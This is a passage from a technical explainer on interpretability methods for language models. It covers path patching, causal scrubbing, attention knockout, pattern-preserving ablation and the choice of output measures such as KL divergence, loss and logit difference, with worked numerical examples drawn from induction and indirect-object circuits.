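Wang and colleagues designed their procedure for a sender and a set of receivers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised it to claims about any set of paths from the input to the output. Each claim divides the paths into important and unimportant ones. If the claim is correct, feeding a different input to the unimportant paths won't change the output.

Paths normally share components, so one cannot simply feed them different inputs. Instead, wherever several components read the same result, each gets its own copy of the computation that produced that result. Repeating this back to the input gives each path its own input.

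Their worked example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a residual stream. With $A(x) = f_0(x) + x$ for the stream after the first layer, the network computes

$$G(x) = f_1(A(x)) + A(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input occurs four times in the expanded formula, once for each path. Numbering the occurrences gives a function with four separate inputs:

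$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

When all four inputs are equal, this is the original network. The input $x_0$ goes straight to the output, $x_1$ goes through the first layer only, $x_2$ through the second only, and $x_3$ through both. If the claim is that the second layer does not use what the first layer writes, then only $x_3$ is unimportant. To test the claim, one sets $x_3$ to the counterfactual input $x_c$ and the other three to the original input $x_r$, and computes $f_1(f_0(x_c) + x_r) + f_0(x_r) + x_r$. If the claim is true, the result equals $G(x_r)$.

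A made-up example shows how this differs from other interventions. Let $f_0(x) = 2x$ and $f_1(u) = u^2$, with an original input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 3.

| Inputs set to the counterfactual | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(2+1)^2 + 2 + 1$ | 12 |
| $x_3$: only the edge from $f_0$ to $f_1$ changes | $(6+1)^2 + 2 + 1$ | 52 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$: $f_0$ changes for all its readers | $(6+1)^2 + 6 + 1$ | 56 |
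| All except $x_3$: only the path through both layers stays | $(2+3)^2 + 6 + 3$ | 34 |
| All | $(6+3)^2 + 6 + 3$ | 90 |

In a deeper model, an edge lies on many paths, so replacing the sender's contribution to one receiver is equivalent to giving $x_c$ to every path through that edge. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but computing each one separately is unnecessary because all the unimportant paths receive the same counterfactual input and can share results.

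Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give other reasons for using a single counterfactual. Suppose three components compute the same function and the model averages their outputs. With one counterfactual input, the average is a value the model would produce on a real text, but with three different inputs, it may not correspond to any text, and later layers may behave unpredictably. A shared counterfactual also accounts for paths that cancel. If $f_0(x)$ is approximately $-x$ on the texts in question, the path through $f_0$ and the direct path each look important alone, though together they contribute almost nothing.

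### One reader or all of them

The values 52 and 56 in the table differ because the output reads $f_0$ directly. A local intervention changes a sender for one receiver, and a global intervention changes it for every component that reads it. A global intervention on the previous-token head replaces the head's output at "ley" in the residual stream.

A global change can't distinguish between different wirings. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two such wirings. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or partly cancels its signal. Ordinary patching of A and B gives the same pattern of results in both cases. A local change to the direct connection from A to the output distinguishes them, because it has an effect only in the second case.

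Attention-level measures have the same problem. If a global change to the previous-token head moves the induction head's attention off "ley", the change may have reached the induction head through a third head. A local change to the induction head's key rules this out.

Global interventions are still useful. To learn what the S-inhibition heads write, Wang and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs for every component that reads them and let the rest of the model recompute. The heads near the end of the circuit influence one another, and a test confined to direct paths would have excluded these interactions.

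### Removing one edge or keeping only the claimed ones

Replacing the value one edge carries, while leaving the rest of the model on the original input, tests whether that edge is necessary. Keeping only the claimed edges on the original input and replacing everything else tests whether they are sufficient. In the numerical example, the output is 12 on the original input and 90 on the counterfactual, a total change of 78. Replacing the path through both layers changes the output by 40, or 51% of the total. Keeping only this path on the original input gives 34, which is 22 away from the original output, so the path recovers 72% of the total. The two percentages would be equal if $f_1$ were linear. They differ because $f_1$ squares its input, so the effect of changing one path depends on what the other path into $f_1$ carries.

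Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score their claims in the second way. Their average unexplained effect is the average distance between the original output and the output with all unimportant paths replaced. To get the proportion explained, they divide this by the average distance when all paths take the counterfactual input, then subtract the result from one. The proportion is negative if keeping a few paths moves the output further from the original than keeping none.

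One claim they tested this way is that an induction head's key depends only on the previous-token head. The test feeds another text to every path into the key that bypasses the previous-token head. In their example prompt, 13 paths into the key keep the original text, one for each token the previous-token head could have read. This test is much more demanding than the seven-step procedure above. If the key needs the edge but also needs several other inputs, the seven-step procedure gives a clear effect, while this test gives a low score.

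Sufficiency tests have their own limitation, which is that they can miss components involved in a behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any majority of them reproduces the behaviour perfectly, so a claim that names only one majority gets a perfect score despite omitting the other components.

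It also matters which prompt the model is running on during the intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which puts counterfactual activations into a run on the original prompt, from denoising, which puts original activations into a run on the counterfactual prompt. If a later component needs both of two senders, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either sender is enough, noising one has no effect, and denoising one restores the behaviour. A researcher who only removes edges from a normal run will therefore miss senders that have a working substitute.

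They illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The circuit has three edges: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. In a run on random words, restoring the first and third edges brings back "Prize", because the head then passes its corrected output to the neuron without a separate intervention on the second edge. Replacing everything outside the circuit preserves the behaviour only if all three edges keep their original input. A restoration can therefore succeed without identifying every edge in the circuit.

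### Blocking attention between positions

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. It prevents one token position from attending to another by setting the attention score $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity before the softmax, so that the weight $A_{ij}$ becomes zero. They did this in all heads of several neighbouring layers at once, using nine layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J.

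The experiment used about 1,200 factual prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should continue with "Apple". Blocking attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the model's answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to collect information about the relation first and the subject afterwards.

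Later work has extended the method to other models. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) applied it to factual prompts in English and other languages, and found in both cases that information from the subject and the relation reached the last position in layers 10 to 20. Mamba models have no attention heads, but one can rewrite part of their computation as something like an attention matrix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reported that it was difficult to block a single link between positions in these models, but *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) ran comparable experiments and found the same dependence on subject tokens in fairly late layers.

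Khan and colleagues used knockout on a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model still chose the option with the right name in 67% of cases. The model computes each option's score at that option's marker token. Blocking attention from these markers to the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced the figure to 16%, while accuracy on unaltered questions stayed at 90%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options had no effect, so the drop was probably not a general result of disturbing those layers. No single head accounted for more than 9 percentage points of the drop. The amount of attention from markers to names predicted which layers mattered (rank correlation 0.73) but not which heads did (0.01).

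Knockout tests an attention link rather than a circuit edge. Blocking the induction head's attention from the final "Durs" to "ley" would show whether the model needs what this head moves from "ley". The block stops the whole value, whichever components wrote it, so it tests all the edges into that value together. It can't test edges into the query or the key, because it overrides the attention score they help determine. Blocking the previous-token head's attention from "ley" to the first "Durs" would remove the record that "Durs" came before "ley" for every component that reads it, not just the induction head.

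Knockout also increases the head's attention to the remaining positions, because their weights must still sum to one. If the blocked position had a weight of 0.9, all the other weights grow tenfold, and the head writes more of what it finds at those positions. If knockout has no effect, the model may still have used the information, which could have reached the receiving position earlier or through a third position.

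### Holding attention patterns fixed

The second intervention on attention keeps the attention weights fixed and changes what the heads carry. In their pattern-preserving ablation, Olsson and colleagues freeze attention as in the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues, but also set one head's output to zero in the second run. Later heads attend exactly where they did before, so the ablated head can affect them only through their values. In a model without MLPs, this is equivalent to subtracting from the logits every term that involves the ablated head.

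A pattern-preserving ablation therefore suits edges into values, and excludes edges into queries and keys by design. It is still global, because it changes the values of all later heads, the input of later MLPs and the logits. To test one value edge, path patching into that value is more precise.

Pattern-preserving ablation can be misleading when the edge runs into a key, as it does for the previous-token head. If the textbook account is right, fully ablating this head would stop the induction head from finding "ley". In a pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head still attends to "ley" because its saved pattern is reused, so the prediction should hardly suffer. Comparing the two ablations therefore gives a rough indication of how much of a head's effect comes from changing later attention patterns. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) ran both and obtained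 similar results, which suggests that the heads in question had most of their effect through values, MLPs or the logits.

In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained small 12-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to follow a chain of paired symbols to its end. To check the resulting circuits, he overwrote the attention of every head so that each useful head attended only to the position the circuit predicted, and the others attended uniformly or to their own position. The mean squared error stayed below 0.05. When he then disabled the useful links one at a time, the error rose to between 0.17 and 0.89.

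The exception was the first useful head in each model, which connects the two symbols of a pair much as a previous-token head would. Disabling it raised the error only to between 0.05 and 0.1. Muşat concluded that this head doesn't contribute directly to the output and instead enables the later heads to function. But the later heads' attention patterns were fixed in this experiment, so the error could not reflect any contribution to their queries or keys. Path patching from the first head into the later heads' keys, with their attention left free to change, would test that contribution directly.

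## Measuring the change in the model's output

GPT-2 predicts the next token by assigning a probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. An output-level measure reduces the changes in all these probabilities to one number. The same intervention on an edge can show a large effect on one measure and none on another.

For example, suppose there are only three possible next tokens, the correct one, A, and two wrong ones, B and C. In the original run, the model gives them probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). One intervention, edit 1, changes these to (0.70, 0.10, 0.20). Another, edit 2, changes the original probabilities to (0.35, 0.10, 0.55).

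### The whole distribution

Write $p_t$ for the probability of token $t$ in the original run and $q_t$ for its probability after the intervention. The next-token KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Edit 1 gives $0.20\ln 2 + 0.10\ln 0.5$, or 0.069 nats, and edit 2 gives 0.45. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A researcher can compute it on any text, because the calculation doesn't require a correct answer.

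The order of the two distributions affects the result. The original usually goes first, as in Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) and Conmy and colleagues' search for circuits. Each token is then weighted by its original probability. Putting the edited distribution first would raise the value for edit 2 from 0.45 to 0.63, because token C would have a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.10.

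KL divergence becomes infinite if the edited model gives zero probability to a token that the original considered possible. In theory a softmax never outputs exactly zero, but computers round very small numbers down. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that this happened with Pythia-160M, a small language model, even in 64-bit arithmetic. The study therefore relied on other readouts, although its KL experiments led to similar conclusions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) instead uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

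$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m).$$

This is the same in both directions and can't exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.693. For edit 2 it is 0.12.

Neither divergence has a sign, so a KL of 0.45 could mean that the model got much better or much worse at predicting the correct token. It could also mean, as with edit 1, that only the probabilities of the wrong tokens changed.

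### The correct token

Cross-entropy loss at one position is $L = -\ln p_y$, the negative log-probability of the correct token $y$. Edit 1 leaves the loss at 0.36, and edit 2 raises it by 0.69, to 1.05.

Loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose it partly for this reason. A path that only moves probability from one wrong token to another doesn't affect the loss, so they hoped that fewer paths would matter for achieving a low loss than for reproducing the full distribution.

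KL divergence is the average rise in loss on text whose next tokens are sampled from the model's original predictions. Under edit 2, for example, the loss would rise by 0.69 if the next token were A or B, and fall by 1.70 if it were C. Weighting these changes by the original probabilities gives the KL of 0.45. The loss on real text can fall after an intervention, even though KL can't be negative. KL can also be tiny when the loss changes a lot. If an intervention lowers the probability of the correct token from 0.001 to 0.0001 and scales up all the others evenly, the loss rises by 2.3 but the KL is only about 0.0014.

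Heimersheim and Nanda point out several weaknesses of log-probability. Once the correct token's probability is close to 1, its log-probability can hardly rise, even if its logit keeps growing. In the indirect object task, the log-probability of "Mary" rises whether a component promotes "Mary" alone or all names. It also rises when a component suppresses competing tokens, which may involve a different mechanism.

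Plain probability has the same weaknesses, and it also doesn't change in proportion to the logits. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this by patching GPT-2 medium, layer by layer, on "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest increase in the logit of the correct answer relative to a wrong one appears as a sudden jump in probability. Someone who plotted only probability might conclude that the answer is computed there, although many layers contributed.

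Accuracy, the proportion of prompts on which the correct token ranks first, is coarser still. A fall in the correct token's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 can change accuracy, while a larger fall from 0.70 to 0.51 can't. An exploratory test that uses accuracy may therefore attribute the whole effect to whichever component happens to change whether the correct token ranks first. Accuracy is more useful for checking a finished circuit, when we want to know whether the model still gets the answer right.

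Even then, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) argues that accuracy does not show whether a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. It counts an answer as right if the correct token outranks every alternative on a fixed list, and also reports the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. Both measures are needed. In Edit 2, for example, the answer would still count as right if the list contained only A and B, even though the model now prefers C.

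### The correct token against a wrong one

The logit difference between A and B is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \ell_A - \ell_B = \ln p_A - \ln p_B,$$

where $\ell$ is a token's logit. The two expressions are equal because the softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit before it becomes a log-probability. Edit 1 raises the difference by 0.69, from 1.25 to 1.95. The model is no more confident in A than before, and the whole increase comes from halving B. Edit 2 halves both A and B, so the difference doesn't change.

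| Readout | Original | Edit 1 | Edit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Loss | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.05 |
| Logit difference, A − B | 1.25 | 1.95 | 1.25 |
| Logit difference, A − C | 1.95 | 1.25 | −0.45 |
| KL from the original | 0 | 0.069 | 0.45 |
| Most probable token | A | A | C |

Edit 1 did not change the loss, while edit 2 raised it by halving the probability of the correct answer. Someone who measured only the A–B logit difference would instead conclude that edit 1 improved the model and edit 2 had no effect.

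The logit difference is still the natural unit for many circuit experiments because it is almost linear in the residual stream. If $x$ is the final stream vector, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the rows of the unembedding for A and B, then, leaving normalisation aside,

$$\mathrm{LD} = (u_A - u_B)\cdot x.$$

Since $x$ is a sum over components, the logit difference is too. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. When "John" is the repeated name, the component always adds 1 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", but its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on everything else the model computes.

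The comparison also excludes effects that the two tokens share. A head that promotes all names equally does not change the difference between "Mary" and "John". Excluding such effects makes sense if the question is how the model chooses between the two names.

Researchers often rescale the logit difference when they restore original activations in a run on a counterfactual prompt:

$$\frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{counterfactual}}}.$$

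A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the original difference. *Beyond Patching* (2026) also uses the denominator as a separate measure of how strongly the model distinguishes the two prompts. If the answer is several tokens long, the study compares only the first token.

On this scale, an intervention that damages the model can appear to restore its behaviour. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the counterfactual. An intervention that damages the model so badly that it predicts all tokens about equally brings the difference to 0 and scores 0.5. It appears to have restored half of the behaviour, but it only made the wrong answer less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the logit or log-probability of each answer separately.

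It also matters which wrong token the reference answer is compared with. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models in which each layer sends a token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. They replaced one expert with another and measured how much the score of the reference answer changed relative to that of a competing token. For every intervention, they used the same competitor, the highest-scoring alternative in the original run. If they had chosen the strongest competitor again each time, the measure's slope would have changed abruptly whenever one wrong token overtook another. They wanted to avoid this because they were testing methods that predict the effects of interventions from gradients. The fixed comparison also works on questions that the model answers incorrectly.

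Fixing the tokens in advance prevents researchers from choosing a flattering comparison after seeing the results, but it can miss changes involving other tokens. In edit 2, this procedure would compare A with B, because B is the strongest competitor in the original run. It would show no effect, even though C has become the model's top answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't track correctness or the text a model would generate.

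Some tasks don't have one obvious wrong answer. For multiple-choice questions with four options, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct option's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four. This measure also detects components that help by suppressing wrong options. On "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", any number above 17 is a sensible continuation, so researchers add up the probabilities of all such numbers and subtract the total probability of the other numbers. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also uses logit differences when the right and wrong answers are single tokens and probability differences otherwise.

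### Loss on text that can be copied

Induction loss covers only the tokens that a language model can predict by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, whereas ordinary loss covers all tokens. Researchers measure induction loss in two ways.

The cleaner way uses the repeated random sequence of the induction score, with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ in each copy. At position $N+k$ the model should predict $t_{k+1}$, so the induction loss is

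$$L_{\text{ind}} = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \ln p_{N+k}(t_{k+1}),$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction made at position $i$. The sum leaves out the first token of the second copy because nothing before it shows that a repeat is about to begin. A uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of $\ln 50{,}257$, or about 10.8 nats, so there is a lot of room for copying to help. The first copy contains nothing to copy and serves as a comparison. If an intervention raises the loss on the second copy but not on the first, it has damaged copying in particular.

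Random tokens are very unlike the model's training text, though, and the heads that copy them may do other things on real text, so the other way is to select suitable positions in natural text. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes one procedure. (Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about a model by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true.) For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers compared two simple predictors of the next token. The first used only how often each possible next token follows the current one in general. The second started from the same frequencies but gave extra weight to whatever had followed the current token earlier in the same text. If the second predictor had a lower average loss by some small margin, the researchers added the current token to a list. They then measured the model's loss only at positions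 where the current token was on the list.

The two-layer model had a loss of 0.160 at these positions. When the researchers replaced the outputs of its two induction heads with the outputs those heads produce on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. This increase of 0.053 is the total effect of the two heads on this measure, and the researchers reported the results of their more detailed tests as fractions of it.

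This selection depends only on the current token, so it includes positions where copying gives the wrong answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found an example in a newspaper article that mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the original model predicted "Folk". After an intervention that weakened induction, the model's loss on "Jazz" was lower. This counts as an improvement in the average loss, although the intervention damaged the behaviour under study.

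Conmy and colleagues used a stricter selection of 40 sequences of 300 tokens, each containing the pattern A, B, …, A, B. They measured KL divergence only on the predictions of the second B, where copying is always correct, but loss would work at the same positions. This selection makes damage to copying easier to detect, but a model that copied indiscriminately would do very well, because every position where copying would be wrong is left out.

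### Averaging over prompts and positions

An edge test normally covers many prompts, and the order in which one averages and takes absolute values can decide the result. Let $L$ be the loss in the original run and $L'$ the loss after the intervention. The two common summaries are

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[L'] - \mathbb{E}[L]\,\big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\,|L' - L|\,\big].$$

If the intervention raises the loss by 0.5 on one prompt and lowers it by 0.5 on another, the difference of means is 0, while the mean absolute difference is 0.5. The edge affected both predictions, but a reader who saw only the difference of means could conclude that it does nothing.

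Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, showed that this kind of cancellation can make a false hypothesis look perfect. They tested deliberately wrong descriptions of small artificial computations they had built. In some cases the swaps made the output better on some inputs and worse on others, which left the average loss unchanged. They expect this mainly when the original model has a fairly high loss, which makes sense because a model that is nearly always right has little room to improve.

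Cancellation can be useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of questions that ask which of two animals is bigger. A model may favour one animal because its name is more common. If the prompts include the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger", this preference helps as often as it hurts, and a difference of means removes it. A comment on the post by Scheurer and colleagues makes a similar case against KL divergence. If part of the model's output is random noise, an explanation that leaves out the noise will score poorly on KL divergence, even if it correctly explains why the model performs well.

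For a claim about a single edge, the mean absolute difference is usually safer than the signed mean, because the claim is about what the edge does on each prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also recommend average KL, whose values can't cancel across prompts because KL is never negative. But neither measure distinguishes a consistent effect from random disturbance. If an intervention raises or lowers the loss by 0.1 at random on each prompt, the mean absolute difference is 0.1 however many prompts there are, so the signed mean is worth reporting too.

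Averages also hide rare effects. An edge can be essential on one prompt in a hundred and still have a small average effect, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the maximum when rare failures matter. Averaging over positions can also hide differences within a prompt. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) suppressed part of the attention output from a chosen layer onwards and recorded the change in prediction at each position separately. Starting at a later layer generally had a smaller effect, but the pattern varied considerably between tokens in the same prompt.

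### Average unexplained effect and proportion explained

The scores that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give whole hypotheses work with any measure of distance $\delta$ between outputs, such as KL divergence or the absolute difference in loss. If $G$ is the full model, and $G_H$ is the model with only the paths that hypothesis $H$ calls important left on the original input $x_r$, the average unexplained effect is

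$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big],$$

and the average total effect is

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\big].$$

The proportion explained is $1 - \mathrm{AUE}/\mathrm{ATE}$. When $\delta$ is a difference in loss, the correct token is always the one that belongs to the original input.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that a large denominator can make a poor hypothesis look good. For example, on a task with two possible answers, a model might usually be right, with a loss of 0.1, but be confidently wrong about the original question when given the counterfactual input, with a loss of 10. If keeping only the supposedly important paths gives a loss of 1.1, the unexplained effect is 1.0 and the total effect is 9.9, so the hypothesis explains 90% of the total effect. But a loss of 1.1 corresponds to a probability of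 only 0.33 for the correct answer, lower than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

They suggest using the loss of a uniform guess as the baseline in such cases. A uniform guess between two options has a loss of 0.69, so for the same model behaviour the denominator falls from 9.9 to 0.59 and the proportion explained becomes −69%.

Dividing by the total effect can also make results on different texts hard to compare. For one of their hypotheses about induction heads, the average unexplained effect was 0.244 over all tokens and 0.219 on tokens where induction helps. These are almost equal, but the total effects were 0.432 and 0.907, so the hypothesis explained 44% of the effect in the first case and 76% in the second. (Elsewhere they report 55% for the same hypothesis over all tokens.) Most of the difference between the two percentages comes from how much the induction heads matter on each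 set of tokens. A reader who saw only the percentages couldn't distinguish this from a difference in how well the hypothesis describes the heads.

### What comparisons of readouts have found

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of these choices. In one experiment, they gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) 145 pairs of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They restored the original MLP outputs, five layers at a time, in runs on a corrupted prompt, and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens.

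| How they corrupted the prompt | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the subject with another | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When another subject replaced the original, the last subject token mattered more than four times as much as the middle ones, as measured by probability. By logit difference, the two were nearly equal, and with noise instead of another subject, the middle tokens mattered more. Earlier work used probability to argue that models recall facts mainly at the last subject token. The comparison shows that the strength of the evidence for that view depends on the output measure, though it doesn't refute the view.

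In their other experiment, Zhang and Nanda looked for two heads in the indirect object circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, that Wang and colleagues had found to lower the logit of the correct name. They restored each head's original output in a run where another name replaced the second "John", and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. They detected both heads when they measured logit difference, but missed 11.10 when they measured probability.

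In the corrupted run the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. A head counted as detected only if it lowered the probability by at least 0.027, and head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022. Replacing all the names had already reduced the probability of the correct name to 0.0005, and measuring probability then detected neither head. The same problem should arise in the other direction. If the correct token has a probability of 0.99 in a normal run, removing an edge that lowers that probability can raise it by at most 0.01.

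Conmy and colleagues compared output measures for finding circuits. Their algorithm goes through the edges one at a time and removes each one unless doing so makes a chosen measure much worse. They ran it once with KL divergence and once with a task-specific measure, then scored how well the remaining edges matched circuits that researchers had found by hand. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 is chance.

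| Task | KL divergence | Task measure |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 (logit difference) |
| Larger number | 0.853 | 0.461 (probability difference) |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 (logit difference) |

Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed measure they tried. Its advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, because it didn't extend to all search methods. With a gradient-based method, logit difference did better than KL on the indirect object task (0.836 against 0.789). They also acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are imperfect standards.

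Their explanation for the poor results is convincing, though. A search that maximises the logit difference can improve its score by removing edges that work against the correct answer. Some of the circuits it found for the indirect object task had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. Because these circuits outscored GPT-2 on the task, they did not describe the model accurately. Searches based on logit difference never recovered the two heads that lower the correct name's logit, and those based on KL divergence recovered them only when allowed to keep many edges. Searches that instead tried to match the model's logit difference were unstable, with values between 1.5 and 5.0 during a single run.

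This is consistent with Zhang and Nanda, who recommend logit difference because it reveals such heads. They measured one head at a time and kept the sign of each effect, so a harmful head's effect appeared as a negative one. An algorithm that treats every increase as good discards that information.

Different readouts sometimes agree. *Weight Patching* (2026) ranked the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by KL divergence and by how closely an internal vector matched a reference, and found nearly identical patterns. The comparison covers one task and relies on visual inspection, so it is weak evidence that the choice of readout doesn't matter in general.

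### Matching the readout to the claim

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several output measures, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and trusting logit difference most if the results conflict. Conmy and colleagues prefer KL divergence. Both recommendations are reasonable for the work each group had in mind, but for testing an edge it is better to choose the measure based on the claim being tested.

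KL divergence is the appropriate measure for testing whether an edge matters to the prediction at all. The loss and logit difference cannot change unless the distribution does, so a KL of exactly zero rules out a change in either. KL also registers unexpected effects, such as the exchange between B and C in edit 1. An unchanged logit difference is much weaker evidence against the edge, because the change may have involved other tokens. In practice, KL is rarely exactly zero. It can also be tiny even when the loss changes substantially, if the correct token was improbable to begin with, so the loss is worth checking too.

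To test whether an edge serves a particular behaviour, we need an output measure that isolates that behaviour and shows whether it got stronger or weaker. For the edge from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" works well, because the circuit is supposed to choose between those two names. The induction edge has no such natural alternative to compare against. When the model fails to predict "ley" after the second "Durs", the lost probability could go to any of thousands of tokens, so picking one for comparison would be arbitrary. Induction loss doesn't require a comparison token. If removing the edge produces a large KL divergence on ordinary text but leaves the induction loss unchanged, the model uses the edge for something, but there is no evidence that it uses it for induction.

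## Why attention and output can disagree

Suppose that removing an edge into a head's key lowers the head's attention to the position of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.4. The model's prediction may get worse, improve, or stay the same, depending on what the head writes when it attends to each position and how later layers respond.

### From attention weights to logits

A head's attention weights affect the prediction only through what the head writes to the residual stream, $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$. Projecting this onto the difference between two tokens' unembedding rows gives the head's direct contribution to their logit difference:

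$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\phi_j, \qquad \phi_j = (u_A - u_B)\cdot W_O W_V x_j.$$

The number $\phi_j$ is how much the head would add to the logit difference if it attended only to position $j$. The calculation accounts for the final normalisation by dividing by the scale used in the original run.

An edge into the query or key changes the weights $A_{ij}$ but none of the $\phi_j$, while an edge into the value changes the $\phi_j$ but not the weights. Since the weights sum to one, any weight that one position loses goes to the others. The effect of moving attention on the output therefore depends on how much the $\phi_j$ differ between positions.

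The table shows this for a head that attends to just two positions. In every row, its attention to the target falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and its attention to the other position rises from 0.1 to 0.6.

| Case | $\phi$ at target | $\phi$ at other position | Direct contribution | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target supports the answer | +2 | 0 | 1.8 → 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Same, but later heads restore 0.8 | +2 | 0 | 1.8 → 0.8 | −0.2 |
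| Target counts against the answer | −2 | 0 | −1.8 → −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Both positions support it equally | +2 | +2 | 2.0 → 2.0 | 0 |

An attention-level measure gives the same result in all four cases. With an edge into the value, attention could stay at 0.9 while $\phi$ at the target fell from 2 to 0.5, cutting the direct contribution from 1.8 to 0.45.

The negative name movers in the indirect object circuit attend to the correct name and lower its logit. If a name occurs twice in a prompt, both occurrences can supply nearly the same value, so it may not matter for the output which one a copying head attends to.

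A head can also write something quite different from the token it attends to. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that attend to "Monday" and raise the logit of "Tuesday", and that do the same kind of thing with numbers, months and letters. An attention map would show only that the head attends to "Monday". Gould and colleagues found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and identified them from the weights by passing each token's embedding through the first MLP, the head's output-value matrix and the unembedding.

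Finally, $\phi_j$ can be close to zero at every position in a head that matters mainly through its effect on later heads, as the S-inhibition heads do.

### The four possible results

An edge test that records both measures has four possible results. The table assumes a local intervention on one input of one receiver.

| Receiver's attention | Output | Edge into a query or key | Edge into a value |
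|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The receiver uses the edge, and the prediction depends on it | Something other than the value has changed |
| Changes | Stays the same | The receiver uses the edge, but there is no evidence that the prediction depends on it | Something other than the value has changed |
| Stays the same | Changes | The attention measure missed a change, or the intervention was not local | The prediction depends on the edge |
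| Stays the same | Stays the same | No evidence for the edge | No evidence for the edge |

When both measures change for a query or key edge, the direction of each change still needs checking. If the edge is supposed to help the model find the answer, removing it should lower attention to the answer's position and make the answer less likely. If attention falls but the answer becomes more likely, that is evidence that the edge is real but has a different role.

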